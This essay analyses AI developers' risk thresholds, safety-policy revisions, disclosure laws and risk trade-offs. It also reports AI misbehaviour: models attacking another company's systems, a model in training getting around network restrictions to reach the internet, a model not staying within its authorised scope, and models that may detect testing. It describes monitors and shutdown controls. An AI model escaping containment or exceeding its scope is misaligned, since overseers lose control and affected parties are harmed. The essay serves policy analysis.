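Anthropic judged that it was too uncertain to go without the ASL-3 safeguards. Its written policy already specified which standard to apply in that case, so staff did not have to invent one during the launch. The policy was less specific about the details. SaferAI found that it described the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse only as high-level outcomes.

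Google had dealt with a similar uncertainty two months earlier by using a lower threshold. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed Google's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattack, set below the level Google considers critical. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began preparing a response plan.

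Under a "cannot rule out" trigger, a developer contains a model unless tests show that it is below the threshold. Poor tests therefore make containment more likely, whereas they would favour release if the developer acted only when tests showed that the model had crossed the threshold. But the developer still has to decide how sure it must be. A model with a 2% chance of being over the threshold would pass if the developer required 95% confidence and fail if it required 99%. Without a stated confidence level, the dispute shifts from whether the model has crossed the threshold to whether the developer is sure enough.

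The threshold can depend on the cost of the response. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $5 billion of damage on average, and safeguards that would prevent this damage cost $50 million. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A halt that cost $2 billion would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 40%. If the damage were $1 trillion, the same halt would be worthwhile above 0.2%. A developer could therefore tighten security on a slight suspicion but require stronger evidence before it stopped training, unless the possible harm was enormous.

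By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). A company that assumes this of every new model no longer uses its tests to decide whether safeguards at that level are necessary.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal activities relating to Astra until they met stricter security controls. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads remained paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run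 on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The written threshold clearly mattered, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, and the company restricted work on Astra before any customer could use it. But the framework gave it little guidance on what those safeguards should be. SaferAI had noted in 2025 that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High capability but not for Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

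One of the new controls is much closer to a definite rule because it sets a deadline, makes particular people responsible and specifies what they should do if they're still unsure. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for signs that a model is stealing data or getting around its safeguards. Alerts suggesting that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary go to safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended this control to all use of Astra with tools.

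According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and began releasing it two days later. It started with selected organisations and planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities.

The framework permitted this because it allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But an outsider who knew on 1 September that Astra was Critical could have predicted only that OpenAI would require safeguards. OpenAI's decision to release the model and restrict one set of its abilities depended on its own judgement that those safeguards were good enough.

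### Limits that move

OpenAI's first framework allowed it to release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to continue developing only models that scored "high" or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Under that framework, OpenAI would have had to justify releasing Astra differently, by claiming that its safeguards had reduced the cyber risk to medium.

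OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a set of improvements, with two thresholds linked to specific commitments and stronger requirements for sufficient safeguards. That claim might have been justified if the revision had not also removed the ceiling.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The earlier policy had committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't provide the required safeguards, with withdrawal of a released model as a last resort. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

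Anthropic's reason for the change was that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. The company also explained the change publicly and at length, which SaferAI contrasts with revisions that other companies made without giving reasons. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it openly, and readers can now judge Anthropic by what it intends to do.

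The new condition is much harder to check, though. To check the old rule, an outsider needed to know what Anthropic's model could do and whether its safeguards were ready. Now the outsider also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic is. Even Anthropic may not know that, since it depends partly on models its competitors haven't released.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to another conditional pledge, Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog argues that at least one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to slow down. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why the company would recognise that point or why it would then stop.

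SaferAI compared the wording of two other companies' policies before and after revisions in 2025. xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases to a statement that it "may" do so. Neither change affects how xAI defines its risk tolerance, so they don't explain the fall in its score for that definition.

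Google DeepMind replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single threshold. It also removed its example of substantial acceleration in AI research, which was a doubling of the speed of progress. It had previously said it would update its safety cases, and changed this to say that it "may" do so.

SaferAI accepts that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly designed, or may have changed only what it publishes. Without a record of the company's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether either of these happened, or whether it revised a threshold because its next model was about to cross it.

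The first premise is therefore true only if the limit stays fixed until the developer has acted on the result. A developer that can rewrite the limit while testing a model can fit the limit to the result, as if it had never set one. If the developer publishes the limit, outsiders can at least see when it changes, which is one reason SaferAI wants explicit tolerances. A developer could go further by applying any looser limit only to models whose training began after it published the change.

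### Containment decided outside the thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it did this because of the evidence that Astra might be Critical and because its models had attacked another company's systems in July. The framework's threshold can explain the restrictions on Astra, but not a pause that also covered other models.

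In September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The containment failure prompted this pause, not a new score on a capability test. IT Home adds that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. People, or a rule, must still decide when to give that instruction.

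Between these two pauses, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop when safety required it, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". This overstates what the framework requires. It calls for sufficient safeguards for models that reach its thresholds, but it doesn't specify how long a pause should last or which other models the pause should cover.

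GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of later judgement. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its 18 November account, OpenAI wrote that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

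Staying within an authorised scope is not one of the framework's capability thresholds. If OpenAI also rated GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical for cyberattack, the framework would have required adequate safeguards, and unreliable behaviour could have counted as a failure to provide them. But OpenAI's explanation refers to its standards in general, not to any threshold. An outsider who had read the framework could not have predicted that this test result would stop the release.

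OpenAI has since made its process more regular. According to its November account, a model moves from research in isolated environments to internal use and then to external release, with a safety review required before each move. Lehane had already described a mandatory test of Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before wider internal use.

OpenAI reviews models at fixed stages, so a model can't move into wider use simply because nobody objected. But OpenAI doesn't publish the result that would make a model fail. Reviewers still have to judge what is sufficient, and senior advisers and a board committee may examine their conclusion.

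Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model also depends on a later judgement. The company will postpone the start of training beyond January if its security and alignment haven't improved enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). One of its written thresholds probably didn't prompt the delay, which appeared in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, two weeks before the filing in which it declared its threshold for automated research met.

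Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know the delay had happened, since they saw neither the original date nor the start of training. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its improvements are enough.

Anthropic is also testing a fixed waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Nobody has to estimate a risk to apply this rule, and every developer could measure the 14 days in the same way. The rule's weak point is its exception for safety and security research, because the same experiment might improve both a model's safety and its capabilities, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

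### The incentive to estimate low

A fixed limit gives a developer a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose the limit on added risk is 5 in a million a year, and analysts estimate that a model adds 8 in a million, assuming that 20 groups attempt an attack each year. If they assume 12 groups instead, the estimate falls to 4.8 in a million and the model passes without any change to the limit. The analysts may be able to justify assuming 12 groups as easily as 20.

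In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls for ways to hold developers accountable for placing a dangerous model in too low a category. She also argues that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, has basic limits as evidence of safety. thezvi worries that any company could produce a risk report that meets the formal requirements without being honest about the danger.

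These are good reasons to fix more than the limit in advance. A developer could publish its method, its estimate of the number of attackers and its pass marks before it tests a model, then explain any later change. It could also add a safety margin, so that a small adjustment to one input would not decide the outcome. Outside analysts could repeat the calculation with their own inputs.

A developer that judges risk case by case can choose both a low estimate and the level of risk it will accept. If it fixes a limit in advance, it can still choose a low estimate, but critics then have only the estimate to examine.

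Outside assessors need access to do their work properly. In November, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work as assessors inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

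When SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks, no company had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. For now, outsiders mostly learn from a developer that its model has crossed a limit. That weakens the second premise in practice, even where the limit is clear.

### The danger of fixing the wrong safeguard

A developer may also commit to a safeguard that turns out not to work. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk management, because the technology changes quickly. OpenAI, for example, had relied on isolated computing environments to contain its models, but concluded after its experience in July that it should not rely on isolation alone. If its policy had named isolation as the sufficient response, a team could have followed the policy and still failed to contain a model.

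Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to the first version of a software product. Companies publish the commitments before they have rigorous support for them, then revise them when they notice problems. He thinks that waiting for mature research could take decades. He also thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they list as open.

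This is a reasonable defence of imperfect commitments, but it relies on companies being able to learn from their mistakes. A company can fix a filter that blocks too many vaccine researchers, but it may not get a second chance if its safeguards fail to stop a pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

A developer can reduce the danger by specifying the result a safeguard must achieve instead of the technology it must use. In the earlier invented example, safeguards had to stop 94% of groups. Staff could replace a failed filter with something better, but the replacement would have to meet the same requirement. The policy could also require that, if a safeguard proves inadequate, the model stay contained until a replacement safeguard passes. A bad choice of safeguard would then delay the company without exposing the public to the model.

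The requirement may turn out to be wrong, and the developer will then need to revise it. The revision is easier to defend if the developer makes it between models, gives its reasons and invites outsiders to check them.

### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's argument that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped alone depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful one stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls from about 2% to 1%. Stopping would increase the total only if it more than doubled the rival's risk.

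If Anthropic stopped, its rival's risk might rise somewhat. Amodei argues that Anthropic's example makes other companies adopt better practices, partly because they compete for the same staff, and a company that fell behind might lose this influence. If Anthropic's risk were 0.2% and its rival's 3%, the rival's risk would only have to rise to 3.2% to cancel the benefit of stopping.

The argument for continuing is strongest for a developer whose own risk is very low. But a developer that has just crossed its limit and can't provide the required safeguards has good reason to doubt that its risk is that low. The argument is therefore weakest in the situation for which Anthropic wrote its old pause commitment.

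Companies have accepted some extra computing and delays without waiting for their rivals. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the workloads it covers. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. That delay was fairly short, and a company might be less willing to wait for years.

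OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that would also apply to their competitors. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Amodei would let an authority block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, he would let the authority set those levels, while OpenAI's proposal for capability tiers doesn't specify the role of governments or the consequences for companies that break the rules.

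A law would also remove doubt about whether competitors can legally agree to slow down together. Without one, regulators might treat such an agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

Until such a law exists, a developer can keep costs down by choosing the narrowest response that brings the risk within its limit. Restricting a model's cyber abilities to approved users costs far less than stopping all training. But if the strongest practical safeguards leave the risk above the limit, the developer has to stop or admit that it is accepting more risk than it said it would.

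## What developers must disclose, to whom and in what words

Outsiders learn about a developer's decisions mostly from documents the developer writes, and different outsiders read these documents for different reasons. One example is the imaginary developer that promised to raise the yearly probability of a large biological attack by no more than 5 in a million.

To judge whether the developer kept that promise, a regulator needs the limit, the estimate and the evidence behind the estimate, including details too dangerous to publish. An outside evaluator needs access to the model and its safeguards to repeat some of the tests. A hospital that builds a tool on the model mainly needs to know which safeguards it must leave on and what would make the developer withdraw the model. Investors also need to know what could stop a launch or force a withdrawal, because either could cut revenue. Most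 members of the public couldn't judge the results of a virology test, so they need the limit and the estimate in plain terms, and the name of someone independent who has seen the rest.

### Who sets the level under each law

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have rules on these disclosures. None of them sets an acceptable level of risk.

| Rule | Who sets the acceptable level | What the public sees | What only officials or auditors see |
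|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, in advance and with reasons | Summaries, where needed | The full report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of the risk from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's act, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The developer | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus unredacted material for the auditor |

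The European code comes closest to requiring a risk tolerance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it is voluntary because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to specifying acceptance criteria for systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. They then decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using each model based on whether they judge that it meets the criteria, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

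Signatories must state and justify their criteria. CSET notes that each company still chooses the level of risk it finds acceptable, but must set it before the assessment. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is stricter about methods, calling for at least state-of-the-art measures unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory reports a model's risks to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI, before putting the model on the market. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office could therefore read a company's reasons for accepting a risk, while the public might learn only that the risk is "acceptable". From August 2026, the Commission can act on these reports by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering recalls.

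### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". These are capability thresholds, so a company can comply without stating a probability of harm.

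The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This definition determines which risks the rules cover, not how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same figures for the same purpose.

The definition excludes information from a model if the public can get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This bears on the dispute over baselines because, on its face, it lets a developer cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The clauses that let developers relax their safeguards when a competitor does so have no such restriction.

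By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This tells outsiders why a limit moved, but the developer can apply the new limit before publishing its reasons. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

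A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). For the smallest company covered, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

The law fines developers for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to choose a loose limit or to describe the limit in words that nobody can show they have exceeded. A developer that sets a limit of 5 in a million and releases a model it estimates at 6 in a million has broken its framework. One that sets a limit of 1,000 in a million and releases a model it estimates at 900 in a million has kept to its framework, although its estimated risk is 150 times as high.

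### New York's lost ban

New York nearly adopted a standard that developers did not write themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply.

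Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her opening proposal was nearly a copy of California's law, and legislators then negotiated some additions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

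That version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the article that contained the ban and adds no similar ban. It lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers again define their own thresholds. However, they must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only that they describe their approach.

Hochul had a point about specificity, since a developer whose model added 5 in a million to the risk of an attack could not have known whether a court would find that unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors and carmakers. The ban would have let a judge find that a developer had accepted too much risk even if it had followed its own policy, and the repeal removed that possibility.

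The first version also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to let the attorney general see the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The new law drops both duties, but it lets an office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps use that power to make developers state their risk tolerances, while leaving them to choose the levels.

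### What an audit covers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

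The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general can also ask for access, but the act permits redactions even then, so a private auditor may see more than the state does.

In the earlier example, an auditor could accurately report that the first developer had exceeded its limit of 5 in a million and that the second had stayed within its limit of 1,000 in a million. The act doesn't direct the auditor to decide whether either limit is reasonable. The audit is still useful, because without it people outside the company might never learn that the first developer had recorded a figure of 6 in a million.

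California passed two audit laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a register that all auditors checking compliance with state AI law must join from 2029, and a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the past year. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies.

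CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Its concern about duplicated work is fair. Common standards would help auditors examine a developer's methods, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

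### Frameworks, system cards, risk reports and safety cases

Besides their safety frameworks, developers explain their models' risks in three main kinds of document. A system card accompanies one model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report gives the company's judgement of the danger from its models, and can cover models that only its staff use. A safety case is the argument that links the evidence to the conclusion.

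In the invented example, the framework would contain the limit of 5 in a million. The system card might report that the filters stopped 94% of simulated attackers. The safety case would explain how the developer got from 94% to an added risk of 2 in a million, and the risk report would add the risk from the developer's other models. If the developer published everything except the safety case, readers would have a test result and a conclusion but could not see how the developer got from one to the other.

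All three state laws let developers use a system card as the report that must accompany a new model. None of the laws requires a safety case, and developers need only publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a company might condense hundreds of pages of internal analysis into a single word.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

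Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" shows that the rating got worse, but not by how much. The risk would have risen tenfold if "very low" stood for 1 in 10,000 and "low" for 1 in 1,000, but it might hardly have changed if Anthropic's estimate had moved from just below the boundary between the two ratings to just above it. Readers also can't tell whether a harmful act had become more likely or the worst plausible act had become more damaging.

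A rating can also worsen for reasons that call for different responses. The new model might be more inclined to deceive people, so the developer should work on its training. It might have the same inclinations but more ability to act on them, which calls for tighter controls. Or the tests might have become less informative, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested, so the developer needs better evidence to tell whether anything has changed.

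Anthropic's other documents give readers little to measure the judgement against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no maximum for this risk, and its August risk report uses similarly vague words. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so it evidently considered a "low" risk acceptable, but it is unclear whether a "moderate" risk would have stopped the release.

The laws against misleading statements are a weak check on words like "low". All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a risk was not "low", but easier to show that a company had published an estimate of 1 in 10,000 when its own analysts had calculated 1 in 100.

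### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tried to solve a similar problem by giving its terms for likelihood fixed meanings. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested whether readers understood these terms as the panel intended. They asked 223 people to read sentences from the panel's report and give the probability they thought each term conveyed. The answers differed considerably from the panel's definitions, even when readers could consult those definitions.

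Budescu and other colleagues later ran a larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages. People tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they read "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Participants who saw the numerical range next to the term in the sentence gave interpretations closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between terms. The pattern was similar across the samples, so the misreadings were probably not caused by a poor translation or an unusual group of readers.

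These results suggest that an AI developer should print a number beside every probability word it uses, because a table of definitions in an appendix won't be enough. The climate panel's scale would not suit severe AI risks. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply both to a risk of 1 in 200 and to one a thousand times smaller, at 5 in a million.

The experiments also don't show that people can use numbers as small as 5 in a million, since the participants judged statements about the climate on a scale from 0 to 100%. It may help if a developer adds that 5 in a million a year means one such attack every 200,000 years on average, if the risk stayed the same, though the developer should still give a range.

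### What a developer may leave out

Some details would help an attacker more than they would help the public. They include the prompts that got past a filter, the laboratory steps the model helped with most, and the layout of the systems that protect its weights. A developer also has good reason to keep its test questions private, since a later model might learn the answers during training.

A terrorist gains nothing from learning that a company will accept an added risk of 5 in a million, or from learning the company's risk estimate, the range around it or who checked it. The case for publishing a safeguard's success rate is less clear. A rate of 94% shows that some attackers get through, which might encourage others to try, but it doesn't show how they do it, and readers need the rate to judge the residual risk.

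The three state laws allow developers to redact information when necessary to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Trade secrets are the broadest category, because a company might claim that its whole method of estimating risk is a trade secret. As a partial safeguard, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. For example, "We removed four prompts that defeated our biology filter" is much more informative than an unexplained redaction. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

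### How outsiders can check the rest

An evaluator with full access can read the withheld material and publish a conclusion in its own words. The conclusion should state whether the evaluator agrees with the developer's estimate, because an evaluator could write "we reviewed the assessment" even if it thought the assessment was badly wrong. The evaluator should also list what it asked for and did not get.

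Such work is expensive and may depend on tools that the developer controls. METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR worked with a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. An investigator that depends on a company for its tools can't easily continue if the company stops cooperating, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

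Outsiders can do some checks without the company's help. Anyone can compare a system card with the framework to see whether any promised tests are missing. Researchers can try harmless versions of dangerous requests on the public product to see how many the filter blocks. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its unredacted report on the day of release. This is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. A regulator who obtained the report years later could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it after an accident.

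Employees are another check, because they may know that a published estimate differs from the one in the company's files. California and Illinois protect staff who report serious dangers. Illinois also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act.

### A model statement

The statement below and all its figures are invented. It continues the example of the biological attack, and a reader who disagrees with one of its inputs can recalculate the estimate. For instance, someone who thinks 60 groups attempt an attack each year would triple the estimate to 6 in a million and conclude that the developer should not have released the model.

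> In any calendar year, our models together must not raise the probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people, anywhere in the world, by more than 5 in a million. We measure the increase against a world without AI models, and we count later attacks that result from help our models gave that year. With our safeguards in place, we estimate the increase at 2 in a million, which is the average of our analysts' estimates, weighted by probability. We think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 0.5 and 4.5 in a million. The estimate rests on a laboratory trial with beginners, a survey of biosecurity experts and tests in which our safeguards stopped 94% of simulated groups. It also assumes that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year. That number is our weakest input, and 50 groups would raise the estimate to our limit. We will suspend the model's biology functions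 within 24 hours if new tests show that our safeguards stop fewer than 90% of groups, or if a government informs us that more than 33 groups are active. Either would raise our estimate to about 3.3 in a million, still below the limit. We will restore the functions only after an outside evaluator agrees that the estimate is below that level again. We have withheld the prompts that defeated our filters and the details of the laboratory tasks. An independent evaluator has read both, and its full conclusion, including its disagreements with us, appears beside this statement.

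## Why it is hard to defend the trade-off in public, and who should make it

In the model statement above, the imaginary developer states how much risk it accepts and how it reached its estimate, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should accept that risk. To do so, it would have to describe what people get in return, and its audience would include people an attack could kill.

### What a full defence would contain

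The biology model described earlier would save 100 lives a year by making medicines available sooner, but it could help terrorists carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. The developer could still save 95 of those lives by offering the biology functions only to vetted laboratories. Suppose it offers them to everyone instead, and this adds 2 in a million to the annual chance of an attack, compared with 0.2 in a million for the restricted version. A full defence of that decision would have four parts.

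| What the developer must show | In the example |
|---|---|
| The harm it accepts | An extra 2 in a million chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or 0.002 expected deaths a year |
| The benefit it expects | 100 lives saved a year |
| Who gets each | Patients with access to the medicines gain, and so does the company; the victims could be anyone |
| Why it took no safer option | Opening the functions to everyone saves 5 more lives a year and adds 1.8 in a million to the chance of an attack |

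The last row matters most, because patients could have nearly all the benefit without general release. The developer can easily defend its choice on these figures. The extra risk is 0.0018 expected deaths a year, so the risk estimate would have to be about 2,800 times too low before general release caused more deaths than it prevented. But if the model could also help someone start a pandemic that killed a million people, and the probabilities stayed the same, the estimate would have to be only about three times too low.

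Even with the first set of figures, the developer would have trouble persuading the public. Some people would object to the comparison itself, and others would not believe the numbers.

### Outrage at trading lives for money

Many people treat life, justice and loyalty as values that nobody should weigh against money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls these sacred values. It calls exchanging one for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two of them, such as one life and another, a tragic trade-off.

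In the first experiment, 127 students recruited from campus political groups gave their reactions to various transactions. Some were routine, such as paying a cleaner, and others were taboo, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine transactions and 4.48 for the taboo ones, but libertarians hardly objected to either.

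The second experiment is closer to a developer's position. Each of 228 people read one version of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. Among participants who read these versions, outrage was highest, at 5.71, when the director thought for a long time and kept the money for the hospital. It was 1.51 when he quickly chose to save Johnny, but 3.43 when he saved Johnny after thinking for a long time.

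Other participants read that the director had one liver to give and two sick boys who needed it. In this case, participants thought better of him when he deliberated for a long time. Their outrage averaged 3.18 when he found the decision difficult and 4.37 when he made it quickly.

A published risk tolerance shows that a company has thought carefully about how many deaths to risk. If the public sees this as a choice between lives and profit, the experiment suggests that the company's careful thought will make people angrier. It also suggests that even a company with a very strict limit may get some blame for having considered a looser one.

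However, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. The developer in the biology example could honestly present its trade-off as tragic, because there are lives on both sides. The hospital's choice may have been tragic too, since better equipment and doctors could save other patients, but the participants read only about salaries and equipment.

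The same presentation would work for a developer that didn't deserve it. One way to check is to ask whether the developer would make the same choice if its revenue didn't count. If it rejected a safeguard to avoid losing customers, it traded safety for money, and defending the choice by talking about patients would be misleading.

Another reply is that everyone accepts limits on safety spending. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) takes an example from US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, who asked whether a regulation costing $100 billion would be worthwhile if it saved ten lives a year for forty years, which is $250 million per life. Breyer compared it to paying an extra $48,077 for a car that was 5% less likely to kill its owner, and few people would pay that much. The comparison shows that safety can cost too much, but car buyers decide for themselves and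 keep the money they save by choosing the cheaper car.

The experiments are limited evidence about AI. Participants rated a story about a named child, whereas a risk tolerance concerns a small chance of harm to people nobody can identify. That difference could reduce outrage before an attack, but it would no longer apply afterward, when the victims would be known.

### Punishment for weighing lives against costs

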